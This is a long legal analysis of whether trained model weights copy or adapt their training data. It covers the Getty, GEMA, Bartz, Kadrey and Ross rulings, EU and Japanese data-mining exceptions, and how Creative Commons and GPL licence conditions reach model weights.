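The problem with Getty's argument is that it seems to reach far beyond AI. Suppose a researcher abroad photocopies an entire guidebook without permission, uses the photocopy to count the castles in each county and sends a one-page table of the totals to London. The table contains no sentence from the guidebook, but on Getty's argument it might still be an infringing copy because making it involved that photocopying. The High Court's reading is closer to what people ordinarily mean by a copy.

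The judge nevertheless thought the point serious enough for an appeal and gave Getty permission in December 2025. She said it had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and for software more generally (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'*). The Court of Appeal listed the case for the week of 9 November 2026, and no judgment has been reported yet. The appeal cannot settle whether training itself infringes, because Getty withdrew that claim. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* notes that the High Court's order expressly states that the court had not ruled on that part of the case.

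If Getty wins, a breach of the training data's licence could make the weights an infringing copy in the United Kingdom, whether or not the model has memorised anything. For example, a foreign company might train a commercial model on photographs licensed only for non-commercial use. If that training would have infringed copyright had it taken place in Britain, the weights would be an infringing copy there, and a British firm that knowingly imported or dealt in them could be liable. The firm could no longer defeat the claim by showing that the weights hold only general patterns, as it can under the High Court's ruling.

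### How far London and Munich disagree

The Munich and English courts had different evidence and answered different questions, so The Freelance goes too far in describing the Munich court as directly contradicting the English one.

| | GEMA v OpenAI | Getty v Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Nine song lyrics | Photographs |
| Evidence that the weights contain them | Simple queries returned the lyrics largely verbatim | None, and Getty accepted that the weights do not store the photographs |
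| Legal question | Does the model reproduce the lyrics? | Is the imported model an "infringing copy"? |
| Answer | Yes | No |
| Position in late 2026 | Under appeal | Under appeal |

If GEMA had presented no recognisable lyrics in Munich and had conceded that the weights stored none, the court's reasoning would have given it no basis for finding a reproduction in the model. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* makes a similar point about the London case, where Getty seems not to have proved that the model generated clearly memorised pictures.

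It is less clear how the English court would have ruled on the lyrics. The 1988 Act treats storing a work in any medium by electronic means as copying it, so an English court could follow the Munich approach. The High Court described weights as the product of learned patterns, but the judge was describing a model whose weights, on the agreed facts, did not store the photographs. The remark is therefore more naturally read as a finding about that model. Read more broadly, it could support an argument that weights never store works, which would conflict with the Munich court's holding that probability weights can be copies.

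For now, the rulings all fit a single rule, that weights are a copy only of the works they have memorised. Getty's appeal is the greater threat to that rule because, if it succeeds, weights would infringe because of how they were made.

### American claims that the model is a derivative work

Claimants in several early American lawsuits made an even broader argument than Getty's. They said that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data simply because the developer trained it on that data. If courts had agreed, every model trained on share-alike material would have been an adaptation of that material, whether or not the model had memorised any of it.

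In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a group of artists sued over Stable Diffusion, and in October 2023 a federal judge in California dismissed their claim that the model was an infringing derivative work. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors made the same claim about Meta's Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria called it nonsensical in November 2023, saying that there was no way to understand the models as a recasting or adaptation of any of the authors' books.

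The reasoning follows from the definition of a derivative work. Weights trained on a novel depend on it, but they are a derivative work only if they also carry over some of its expression. For Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, later measurements fit this outcome rather well, since the largest of the first Llama models could reproduce well under 1% of the book.

The artists then amended their complaint to allege that Stable Diffusion contains their works in mathematical form, and in August 2024 the judge allowed their copyright claims to proceed. A judge has to assume at that stage that plausible allegations are true, so the order made no factual finding about the model. But it shows that the earlier dismissal had not ruled out a claim based on what the weights retain.

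Lemley and Cooper also distinguish derivative works from copies. American courts have rejected the idea that a model is by definition a derivative work of its training data, but they have not yet ruled on whether a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it. The cases about training do not answer this, because they concern the copies in the dataset, which developers admit making and defend as fair use. Meta later won *Kadrey* on fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), the judge assumed that the models retained compressed copies of the authors' books and considered whether the training was fair.

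### When an American court might find a copy

In May 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office adopted the same test for the right to make copies and the right to make derivative works, which is whether the weights retain a substantial amount of a work's protected expression. It reasons that if a model produces a near-exact copy of a training text, and the prompt did not supply the wording, the weights must contain that wording in some form. The Munich court held something close to this six months later. The Office advises Congress, and its reports do not bind judges.

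Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to be somewhat more demanding. Courts have never had to decide whether an object is a copy of a work if it might or might not produce that work in use, and Lemley and Cooper find little help in the statute or the case law. They predict that courts will take a functional approach and treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if extracting it is straightforward. Lemley formerly represented defendants in *Andersen*, *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, but the prediction does not obviously favour developers, since it would make some of the best-known models copies of some very popular books.

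The prediction is fairly clear at the extremes. Llama 3.1 70B would be a copy of a *Harry Potter* book, because it generates nearly all of the book from its opening words. It would not be a copy of passages from *The Da Vinci Code* that would take 10²¹ attempts to obtain, although the probabilities show that it has memorised them. The Copyright Office's test could give a different answer for those passages, because it depends on what the model has retained.

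Cases in the middle are likely to be harder. The same model reproduces far more of *Beloved* with prompts of 800 tokens than with prompts of 50. Someone who can type in 800 tokens of a novel at a time already has the book, so a court might reasonably deny that this is straightforward extraction. But the weights are identical in both tests. If their legal status depends on how easily people can extract a work from them, it could change when someone publishes a better prompt, long after the model's release.

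Lemley and Cooper call the functional approach unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law, but they think it is the most likely result under current law. The Munich court's reliance on simple prompts supports that prediction, although the court did not have to decide what would happen if the lyrics had been difficult to obtain.

To find out whether a share-alike or attribution condition applies to the weights, a developer would therefore have to test whether prompts that an ordinary user might try can elicit the licensed works themselves. If the developer then publishes the weights, a test that found nothing may not settle the question, because anyone who downloads them can keep testing.

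## When a legal exception makes the licence unnecessary

A developer whose training copies fall under a legal exception does not need the data's licence for those copies. The exceptions vary between countries, and even the broad ones do not cover some of what developers do with a model after training.

### How an exception displaces a licence

Suppose a farmer lets walkers cross a field for a pound, and a public footpath runs across the same field. People who keep to the path owe nothing, because the law already lets them walk there. The farmer can't change this by raising the price.

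Under a public copyright licence, the owner permits use of a work on conditions. A user who breaks the conditions loses the permission and infringes copyright, unless the copying would have been lawful without permission.

Creative Commons wrote the same rule into its licences. Under section 2(a)(2) of version 4.0, a person whose use falls under an exception is outside the licence and can ignore its conditions. These exceptions are fair use and any other limit on copyright "and Similar Rights", a term that includes the European database right. The GNU General Public License, a common share-alike licence for software, also acknowledges users' fair use rights.

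The clause applies to each use separately. A critic who quotes two sentences from an essay under a non-commercial licence in a paid magazine can normally rely on an exception and ignore the licence. If the magazine then reprints the whole essay, it needs the licence and breaches the non-commercial condition.

A supplier who wants to forbid uses that an exception allows has to obtain a promise from the user by contract.

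Crediting a dataset as a precaution costs a developer little, but a commercial developer cannot follow a non-commercial condition without giving up the business.

### Fair use in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

The four factors of American fair use are the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much the user took, and the effect on the work's market. No single factor is decisive, and a developer may not learn whether its use is fair until someone sues.

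In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco applied the factors to language models within two days of each other. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic for using their books to train Claude. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for using their books to train Llama. Both judges ruled that the training was fair use, but for partly different reasons.

On the first factor, the purpose of the use, both judges found the training highly transformative. People buy novels to read them, whereas the developers copied them to build a general tool for producing text. The second factor favoured the authors because novels and other expressive books are close to the core of what copyright protects, but neither judge gave that factor much weight. On the third factor, the amount copied, both accepted that copying whole books was reasonable for this purpose.

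They disagreed about the market. In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup compared the authors' fear of competition from AI-written books to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison, because a model lets one person produce countless competing books in a fraction of the usual time. Chhabria considered three kinds of harm:

- Readers might obtain the authors' books from the model. This argument failed because tests had drawn no more than 50 words of any of the authors' books from Llama.
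- The authors lost the fees that Meta might have paid for a training licence. Chhabria thought this circular, since an owner can lose a fee only by being entitled to charge it, and that was the question before the court.
- Books written with the model might flood the market and reduce sales of human-written ones. Chhabria thought this argument could often succeed, but the authors had brought almost no evidence for it.

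Meta won because of that gap in the evidence. Chhabria added that the ruling did not establish that Meta's training was lawful, and he expected that developers would need permission in many other cases.

The argument about lost fees matters to anyone who offers data free for non-commercial use and sells commercial licences separately. Such an owner can point to actual customers and prices, so the loss is less hypothetical than it was for the novelists. But both San Francisco judges refused to count lost fees for training licences. An owner who gives the data to everyone and asks only for credit would have even more trouble showing a loss.

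How a developer obtained its copies can also affect the result. Anthropic had bought and scanned many printed books, but it had also downloaded more than seven million pirated ones and kept them as a permanent library. Alsup excused the scanning and the training but not the pirated library. Creative Commons notes that he contrasted that library with Google's scanned books, which Google and its partner libraries had taken great care to secure. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Chhabria gave piracy less weight in the case against Meta, which had also used pirated books.

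### A legal search engine trained on its rival's summaries

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training rejected the fair use defence. On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence, a legal-research company that had closed in 2021, and in favour of Thomson Reuters. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) notes that, unlike most pending cases, this one does not involve generative AI.

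Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court opinions. Its editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each opinion, and link each one to the passage it summarises. Ross wanted to build a search engine that answered plain-language questions with passages from opinions. According to Judge Montgomery-Reeves's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Ross's contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos. Each memo contained a question and four to six passages, which the contractors graded "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant".

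The writers based thousands of the questions on headnotes. If a headnote read "A tenant who leaves early owes rent until the landlord finds a replacement", the writer could turn it into a question with hardly any change. The "great" answer was usually the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Software then converted the memos into machine-readable form and trained the search engine to recognise which passages answer which questions.

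Ross used Westlaw's headnotes to train a system that showed customers only the words of judges, which nobody owns. This changed the headnotes' form about as completely as possible, but the court still found that Ross had used them for a "highly similar purpose". *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Westlaw uses headnotes to help researchers find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a product that did the same. The training step made at most a slight difference to the court's finding.

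The Supreme Court's ruling on Andy Warhol's portrait of Prince supports this approach. Under that ruling, if a commercial use shares the original's purpose, the first factor will probably count against it unless the user has another justification for copying. The Court contrasted the portrait with Warhol's paintings of Campbell's soup cans, which closely reproduce a label made to advertise soup but use it to comment on consumerism. The trial judge in Ross's case used the same test in 2025, weighing the commercial nature of the copying against any difference in purpose, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*.

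Earlier in 2026, the Third Circuit had reached the opposite result about UpCodes, a website that republished technical standards word for word after lawmakers had made them part of building codes. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports that the court thought this was probably fair use, because the site had the distinct purpose of telling people what the law is. The standards' publisher had also failed to prove that the site was taking its market.

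Ross also relied on software cases in which programmers had to copy code to reach parts that copyright does not protect. According to Brinsa, the court replied that Ross had no such need. Ross had about ten million free court opinions from which its contractors could have written their own questions, but they used the headnotes because that was easier.

This also affected the third factor. The 2,243 headnotes in dispute were only about one in 12,500 of Westlaw's 28 million, but Ross had taken more than it needed, and each headnote was a complete work. As for the effect on the market, Ross had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

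| Factor | *Bartz* (training copies) | *Kadrey* | *Ross* (appeal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | For Anthropic | For Meta | Against Ross |
| Nature of the works | Against Anthropic | Against Meta | Slightly for Ross |
| Amount copied | For Anthropic | For Meta | Against Ross |
| Effect on the market | For Anthropic | For Meta, for lack of evidence | Against Ross |
| Result | Fair | Fair | Not fair |

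The appeal in *Ross* did not depend on whether the search engine's parameters had retained any headnotes. This counts against the view that abstraction alone frees a model from its training data's licence.

Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. The court stressed that Ross's system created no new text, and called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the court's reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately. Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that this reasoning could hurt those defendants. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court did fair use a disservice and should not have found the headnotes protectable.

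The reasoning about purpose doesn't seem to depend on whether a system writes text or retrieves it. A company that trains a medical chatbot on a rival's encyclopaedia to win over its subscribers looks a lot like Ross. The developer of a general-purpose model can still argue, as Anthropic and Meta did, that its purpose differs from that of any one source. The Third Circuit's rulings also don't bind the Californian courts that hear many of the cases against AI developers.

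Courts also have not settled whether harm to a market for training data should count. In *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*, Bibas (2025) ruled against Ross at trial level and counted harm to a potential market for legal AI training data, a kind of harm that the San Francisco judges later refused to consider. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, criticises the decision for barely explaining how Ross's copying differed from other hidden copying that courts had excused, such as Google's scanning of books.

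### Text and data mining in the European Union

European Union law lists specific exceptions instead of providing a general fair use defence. The most important one for commercial developers is Article 4 of the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market. It lets anyone with lawful access to works copy them for text and data mining, even for profit, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. Article 3 gives universities, libraries and similar bodies an exception for scientific research, and owners cannot opt out of it.

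These exceptions also cover acts that would otherwise infringe the database right, so they can make a licence unnecessary for a collection of facts, such as a database of train times, as well as for essays or photographs.

A developer has lawful access to an article if the publisher has put it on the open web or if the developer pays for a subscription that includes it. Downloading it from a pirate site does not count as lawful access. American law treats how a developer obtained data as one consideration among several. According to Brinsa, the appeals court in *Ross* held that attempts by the company's staff to get into Westlaw under false pretences counted against Ross, to whatever extent good faith still matters.

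Whether Article 4 covers AI training depends on what mining means. The directive defines it as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, including "patterns, trends and correlations" (Szpunar, 2026, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*). Training a model fits this definition fairly well. Critics reply that lawmakers in 2019 had in mind tools that produce findings about texts, such as a list of genes that medical papers often mention together, not tools that produce more texts.

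The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes it hard to defend the critics' view that Article 4 of the Copyright Directive does not cover training. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting reservations of rights under Article 4, which would make little sense if that article had nothing to do with training.

Szpunar, the Advocate General in the Hungarian dispute over Google's chatbot, also thinks that the exception generally permits training, though his view is provisional and does not bind the judges. He concludes that the three-step test does not call for a narrower reading of the exception. This test is an international rule that limits exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner.

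Others worry about the economic effects. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars that commented on the case, urged the judges to be cautious. It fears a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which foreign multinationals supply AI as a service and creators still lack control and a fair share of the revenue. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 market assumptions in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them unsourced. The central one is that publishers can bargain. If they cannot, the right to opt out may bring them little money.

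### Whether a non-commercial or share-alike licence is an opt-out

Article 4 requires owners to reserve the right "expressly" and in an appropriate way. For material on the open web, this means using a machine-readable form, such as metadata or a file that lists the pages automated programs should not visit. The directive does not mention public licences, so it is unclear whether a non-commercial licence alone is enough to reserve the right.

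One argument for treating a non-commercial licence as an opt-out is that someone who publishes photographs under one has made it plain that they do not want companies to exploit them without asking. The non-commercial licences also contain the words "expressly reserves", and Creative Commons supplies each licence in a form that software can read. A recital to the directive accepts a website's terms and conditions as a possible way to make a reservation.

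A licence notice also has a practical advantage over a blocking file. Open licences encourage people to republish material, and a blocking file on the photographer's own site has no effect on other sites that carry the pictures. A licence notice should accompany every copy, because users must keep it.

The opposing case relies on the word "expressly". A non-commercial licence limits the permission the owner gives and does not mention mining. The words "expressly reserves" appear in a sentence about collecting royalties, which is a different right. Many owners also chose their licences years before the directive existed, so they cannot have meant to use an option it created.

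Treating the licence as an opt-out would also produce a strange result. Companies may mine pictures that a photographer posts with no notice, because that photographer has reserved nothing. Yet they could not mine the pictures of a more generous photographer who allows everyone to share them non-commercially. The second photographer has stated only what the licence permits, so it is hard to defend this result as a reward for owners who speak up.

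Under the Creative Commons clause on exceptions, the licence does not apply where a legal exception does. But an opt-out prevents the exception from applying, so one has to decide whether the owner has opted out before relying on the clause. The clause does suggest that the drafters were not trying to restrict exceptions, which counts against reading the licence itself as containing an opt-out.

A non-commercial licence alone is probably not an opt-out. A share-alike condition is even less likely to be one, because it allows commercial copying and restricts only how people share adaptations.

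Courts may read the requirement of machine-readable form strictly, as a German case shows. A photographer sued LAION, a non-profit that builds image datasets, for downloading a picture from an agency's website. The site's terms, in ordinary English, prohibited automated programs. A Hamburg court suggested in 2024 that such wording might be machine-readable, but the appeal court disagreed in December 2025, because nobody had shown that software could act on it reliably in 2021, when LAION made the copy. Current language models read such sentences easily, so the same words might be a valid reservation today.

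An owner can avoid the uncertainty by adding a separate machine-readable reservation. This removes the exception but leaves the licence in place, so a commercial developer in the EU has to rely on the licence or ask for permission.

| Terms on the data | No separate reservation | Separate reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Exception applies | Developer must follow the licence |
| Share-alike | Exception applies | Developer must follow the licence |
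| Non-commercial | Exception probably applies | Developer must ask for permission |
| No licence | Exception applies | Developer must ask for permission |

### Broader and narrower exceptions elsewhere

Japan's exception is broader. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, allows people to use a work for data analysis and for other purposes that do not involve enjoying the thoughts or feelings it expresses. It covers commercial training, and owners cannot opt out by posting a notice. It does not apply where the use would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. The Japanese government's standard example is copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis, so a company could not copy one without paying. Training a model to reproduce a particular illustrator's pictures would also fall outside the exception, because the developer would want people to enjoy them.

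The United Kingdom's exception for text and data analysis is narrower. It covers people who have lawful access to a work and analyse it solely for non-commercial research, and it overrides contract terms that would prevent such research. Most of these people could already rely on a non-commercial licence if the owner had offered one. A company that trains a commercial model cannot use the exception to avoid the licence.

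Which country's copyright law applies generally depends on where the copying takes place. Suppose a company wants to train a commercial image model on photographs licensed only for non-commercial use, and the photographer has not separately reserved any rights. In Japan or Germany, an exception would probably allow the training. In the United Kingdom, the company would need the photographer's permission. In the United States, it would have a reasonable but uncertain fair use argument.

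Training a model abroad may not remove the problem. Under a recital to the AI Act, a provider that puts a general-purpose model on the European market should have a policy for respecting opt-outs, wherever it trained the model. British law on imported copies could have a similar effect if Getty wins its appeal over Stable Diffusion.

### Acts that a training exception does not cover

An exception that excuses the training copies may not excuse what happens before or after training. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup considered the scanned books, the pirated library and the training copies separately, and did not reach the same result for all three. In *Kadrey*, the ruling on training left open whether Meta had unlawfully distributed pirated books while downloading them through a file-sharing network.

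Article 4 allows people to copy works and extract data from databases, and to keep the copies for as long as mining requires, but not to distribute the works to the public. A developer who publishes weights that contain a memorised story therefore needs another justification for distributing it, even if one rejects the Munich court's view that the exception does not cover memorised works at all.

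American developers face a comparable difficulty. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books, and Alsup noted that the case would have been different if they had. Anthropic had placed filters between the model and its users. A developer who releases the weights cannot enforce such filters, because anyone who downloads the file can run the model without them. *Kadrey* involved weights that Meta had released, but the tests in that case had found only short fragments of the thirteen plaintiffs' books, so we can infer little from the result about a book that Llama can recite from beginning to end.

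Outputs can need permission even if the training did not. In the Hungarian case, Szpunar considered chatbot answers based on articles just retrieved from the web. The Court of Justice of the European Union reports his view that an answer that only relays facts does not infringe the publisher's right. An answer may infringe if it reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original, or if the chatbot bypassed a paywall to get the article. The provider would be responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model or if it has failed to take credible and effective measures to prevent it.

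The licence still matters for any act that no exception covers. Article 4 might allow a company to train a chatbot on a share-alike encyclopaedia without crediting anyone. But if the chatbot then gives users most of an entry word for word, the company needs the licence for that copy and must credit the source as the licence requires.

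## How far Creative Commons and open-source software licences reach into a model

When a developer has to rely on a licence, the developer's duties depend on how the licence defines its terms. The share-alike conditions in Creative Commons licences and the GNU General Public License (GPL) use definitions that refer to copyright law. Neither condition can therefore apply to weights that contain nothing protected by copyright or a similar right, however much the licensed material shaped them.

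### Adapted material in the BY-SA licence

Wikipedia's text carries version 4.0 of the Attribution-ShareAlike licence (BY-SA) from Creative Commons. Anyone who makes "Adapted Material" from the text and shares it publicly must put it under the same licence or a compatible one. A new item is Adapted Material if it passes three tests:

1. It is derived from the licensed work or based on it.
2. It translates, alters, arranges, transforms or otherwise modifies that work.
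3. It does so "in a manner requiring permission" under the licensor's copyright or similar rights.

The table applies these tests to four things that someone might make from a Wikipedia article about herons.

| Item | Based on the article | Modifies it | Needs permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A French translation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A count of how often each word appears | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weights that retain only facts about herons | Yes | Yes | No |
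| Weights that can recite the article | Yes | Arguably | Yes, unless an exception applies |

Almost any model trained on the article passes the first test, and most pass the second, because "transforms" is broad enough to cover turning text into numbers. The outcome therefore depends mostly on the third test, which the drafters deliberately left to each country's copyright law. Another clause provides that the licence puts no conditions on any use that would be lawful without permission.

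Creative Commons' *ShareAlike interpretation* notes that the effect of a ShareAlike licence may differ from country to country. The same weights could be subject to share-alike in Germany, where a court has found memorised lyrics in a model, but not in a country whose courts require more evidence of copying.

People who think that a model is a derivative work of all its training data would answer the third test differently. Franceschelli and colleagues take roughly that view, and Lee and colleagues describe training as encoding features of the data in the model. If a court agreed that encoding any features was enough, every model trained on Wikipedia would be Adapted Material. American judges have so far rejected this argument when claimants could not identify any of their own material in the model.

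Szkalej and Senftleben (2024) reach a narrower conclusion under European Union law in *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning*, the most detailed study of the problem. They argue that a trained model is Adapted Material only if it still contains protected traces of the licensed work. They think this will rarely be the case, and that the share-alike condition will usually not carry over to the finished model.

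Even a short extract may count as a protected trace. The Court of Justice of the European Union has held that 11 words can be protected if they reflect the author's own creative choices. The usual extraction test looks for matches of about 37 words, so a model could pass it and still contain protected fragments, although some shorter matches would be guesses rather than memorised text.

Szkalej and Senftleben wrote before researchers had extracted nearly whole books from Llama 3.1 70B and before the Munich rulings. Their expectation still holds for the typical work but is less certain for popular Wikipedia articles. They suggest that a judge might require the developer to prove that no protected traces remain in the model. That would be difficult to prove for a work that appeared many times in the training data.

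### Memorised text as a copy in another format

A model that has memorised an article word for word has arguably not adapted it, because the weights might count as another format of the same text. The BY-SA licence lets people use the work in any format and make the technical changes this requires, and it provides that such changes alone never produce Adapted Material. Someone who converts a Wikipedia article from a web page to a PDF has made a copy, and the share-alike condition for adaptations doesn't apply to the PDF.

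On this reading, a model that can recite 20 articles resembles an anthology. A Creative Commons share-alike licence lets a publisher include an unmodified photograph in a larger work and license the rest of that work on any terms. The model's developer would have to credit the 20 articles and could not restrict what people do with them, but the share-alike condition would not extend to the other contents of the weights.

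The comparison with a book is imperfect because a reader can cut a photograph out of a book, but nobody can separate a memorised article from the rest of the weights. Creative Commons treats a translation as an adaptation partly because the original is inseparable from it, and under share-alike the translator's own contribution must then carry the same licence. A model that reproduces an article with changes also seems closer to an adaptation than a copy. Courts have not yet decided whether a model is an adaptation. If it is, share-alike covers the whole file rather than only a few texts inside it.

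The attribution requirement is easier to apply, because it covers both copies and adaptations once somebody shares them. Under the licence, sharing includes communicating a work to the public and making it available online. If other courts follow the Munich ruling on Suno's model, a company might have to give attribution even if users reach the model only through a website and never receive the weights.

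Licences reach training datasets more clearly than weights, because datasets contain the works themselves. Szkalej and Senftleben think that a published dataset containing share-alike works may have to carry the share-alike terms. If its publisher drops those terms, developers who download the dataset would be training on unlawfully distributed copies, and could lose the European text and data mining exceptions, which require lawful access.

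### Non-commercial data and later sale of the weights

Creative Commons' non-commercial licences prohibit uses "primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". The test applies to the use, whoever the user is, so a company may use the licensed material in a free public project, but a charity may not use it in a product it sells.

Suppose a university in a country without a suitable copyright exception trains a model on photographs under a non-commercial licence. It publishes the weights free of charge, and a company then builds a paid service on them. If the weights can reproduce some of the photographs, the company needs permission to copy those, which the licence doesn't give for commercial use. If the weights retain only general patterns, the company is not using the photographs in any way that needs permission, so the non-commercial condition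 doesn't apply.

The result would probably differ if the company had paid the university to train the model for it, because the training copies would then have been made for a commercial purpose, in breach of the licence. A developer who follows Creative Commons' cautious advice to keep every stage non-commercial does not need to draw these distinctions, but may give up sales that the licence does not prohibit.

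### Works based on a GPL program

The GPL, from the free-software project GNU, is the best-known share-alike licence for software. Version 3 defines modifying a program as copying from or adapting all or part of it "in a fashion requiring copyright permission", except by making an exact copy of the whole program. The result is a work "based on" the program, and anyone who distributes such a work must license all of it under the GPL.

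Like the BY-SA licence, the GPL refers to copyright permission, so copyright law determines whether one work is based on another. A programmer who reads a GPL program to learn how it sorts a list and then writes a new sorting routine has not made a work based on it, but one who pastes 200 lines of it into another program normally has.

The GPL may nevertheless reach further into a model than BY-SA does, because its definition of modifying a work includes copying *from* part of it. If a model has memorised one substantial function from a GPL program, its developer has arguably copied from the program in a way that needs permission, even if the function is unchanged. The developer could reply that the GPL exempts separate works that merely share a storage medium, such as two unrelated programs on one disk. That argument is weaker for weights, because the same numbers encode both the function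 and everything else in the model.

The GPL's duties begin when someone gives others a copy. A company that runs a model on its own servers and sends users only its answers is not distributing the weights, so it does not have to release them. But if an answer contains a GPL-licensed function, the user receives a copy of that function.

Publishing a GPL model would also mean providing its source code, which the licence defines as the preferred form of the work for making changes. Programmers have disagreed for more than 20 years about what this means for files such as sound recordings and firmware, and they now disagree about models too. Someone who wants to adapt a language model to legal documents usually starts from the weights, which suggests that the weights themselves count as source code. But removing a flaw that comes from the training data may require the data.

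If the training data count as the model's source code under the GPL, many developers could not comply, because the European text and data mining exceptions do not let them republish the works. A developer who relied on an exception for some of the data, and whose model memorised GPL code from the rest, might then be unable to publish the weights at all, because the GPL forbids distribution by anyone who cannot meet all its terms.

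### Linux as a model

In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which decides what counts as an open-source licence, was drafting a definition of open-source AI that did not make the licence of the training data a condition. Michael Bommarito (2024) responded in *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model* with a network of 5 million weights that memorises version 1.0 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and prints its source code. He built it to show what could go wrong if people ignored the licences of training data.

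The kernel is licensed under version 2 of the GPL, but Bommarito released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse material in a closed commercial product if they keep the copyright notice. According to Bommarito, the model met every requirement of the draft. If the MIT licence validly covered everything in the file, a company could obtain the kernel's code from the model and sell it without sharing its changes, which the GPL forbids.

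Bommarito calls the model a compressed representation of the kernel, and asks whether someone who dropped 5% of a program's files and compressed the rest could relicense the result. Almost everyone would say no, because most of the program would still be there. The same answer should apply to weights that can reproduce the kernel.

The experiment therefore refutes the claim that fitting a network to data always frees the data from its licence. It also shows that a developer can't give away rights that belong to somebody else. The MIT licence may cover whatever Bommarito contributed, but only the kernel's authors can license their code.

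What the experiment leaves open is how much licensed material an ordinary model contains. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, 5 million weights can hold

5,000,000 × 3.6 bits = 18 million bits = 2.25 megabytes

Bommarito's model had room for about nine compressed novels but only one program to store, and Bommarito wanted it to reproduce that program. An ordinary language model trains on far more text than its weights can hold, and its developer wants it to write new text.

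A model's purpose also affects the legal exceptions. A model made to print the kernel serves the same purpose as the kernel's own source files, so a transformative-use argument would be very weak. The developer of a general coding assistant has a better argument for the copies made in training, even if the assistant has memorised some of the same code.

Bommarito anticipated the objection that the model was a toy, and the post cites research on memorisation in larger models. When nobody engaged with the example, Bommarito followed it with output from GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, alongside a source file from the Linux kernel. The second example is better evidence about ordinary models, since nobody trained GPT-4o to copy Linux. But the kernel is among the most widely copied programs, so developers of obscure GPL programs can infer little about their own code from this example.

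### Credit for millions of authors

A model trained on a large web collection may draw on the work of millions of authors. If the attribution condition applied to all of it, the developer would need to pass on each author's name, the copyright and licence notices and, where practicable, a link to the original, if the author had supplied them.

Storing the credits would take little space. A list of 10 million works at 100 characters each comes to one gigabyte, while a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. The BY-SA licence also lets people give credit in any reasonable manner for the medium, and gives the example of linking to a page with the required information. For Wikipedia, a developer could link to the articles, whose history pages list the contributors.

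Finding out whom to credit is much harder. Creative Commons' *Attribution and AI Outputs* (2026) describes a web page with text by one author, comments by another and pictures from a third source, where the developer may know only the page's address. The brief suggests that an output could credit the model and its training datasets, as far as these are known, but says that crediting the individual items that contributed to an answer is difficult.

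The author of a memorised article would learn very little from a list of datasets, and users would not learn from it that they were reading that author's words. A chatbot that searches the web while it answers can identify the page it has just retrieved, and Creative Commons recommends that such systems link to the particular work.

The legal duty covers only works that the developer shares in original or modified form, not the whole training collection. But the developer usually can't tell which works it is sharing.

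Breaking a condition of the BY-SA licence ends the user's permission automatically, but the permission returns if the user corrects the breach within 30 days of discovering it. A developer who discovers a missing credit can correct it in minutes by adding a name to a list. Selling a model that contains a non-commercial poem is harder to correct, because nobody can reliably delete the poem from the weights. The developer would probably have to stop selling the model or get the poet's permission.

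### Conflicting share-alike licences

If share-alike applied to the whole weights file, no licence could satisfy both sets of terms for a model trained on BY-SA and BY-NC-SA material. An adaptation of BY-SA material must carry a licence with the same elements, attribution and share-alike. An adaptation of BY-NC-SA material must carry a licence that also includes the non-commercial element.

Suppose a model can reproduce an encyclopaedia article under BY-SA and a short story under BY-NC-SA. Releasing the weights under BY-SA would let people sell them, which the story's licence forbids, but BY-NC-SA would add a restriction that the article's licence forbids. No licence satisfies both authors, so the developer would need separate permission from one of them.

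Software licences add further conflicts. Creative Commons accepts only the licences it has named as compatible, however similar another may be. It has named version 3 of the GPL, so an adaptation of a BY-SA article may be released under that licence. But the Linux kernel is available only under version 2, which is incompatible with version 3. The same impasse would therefore arise for a model that had memorised both the article and part of the kernel as for the one with the short story.

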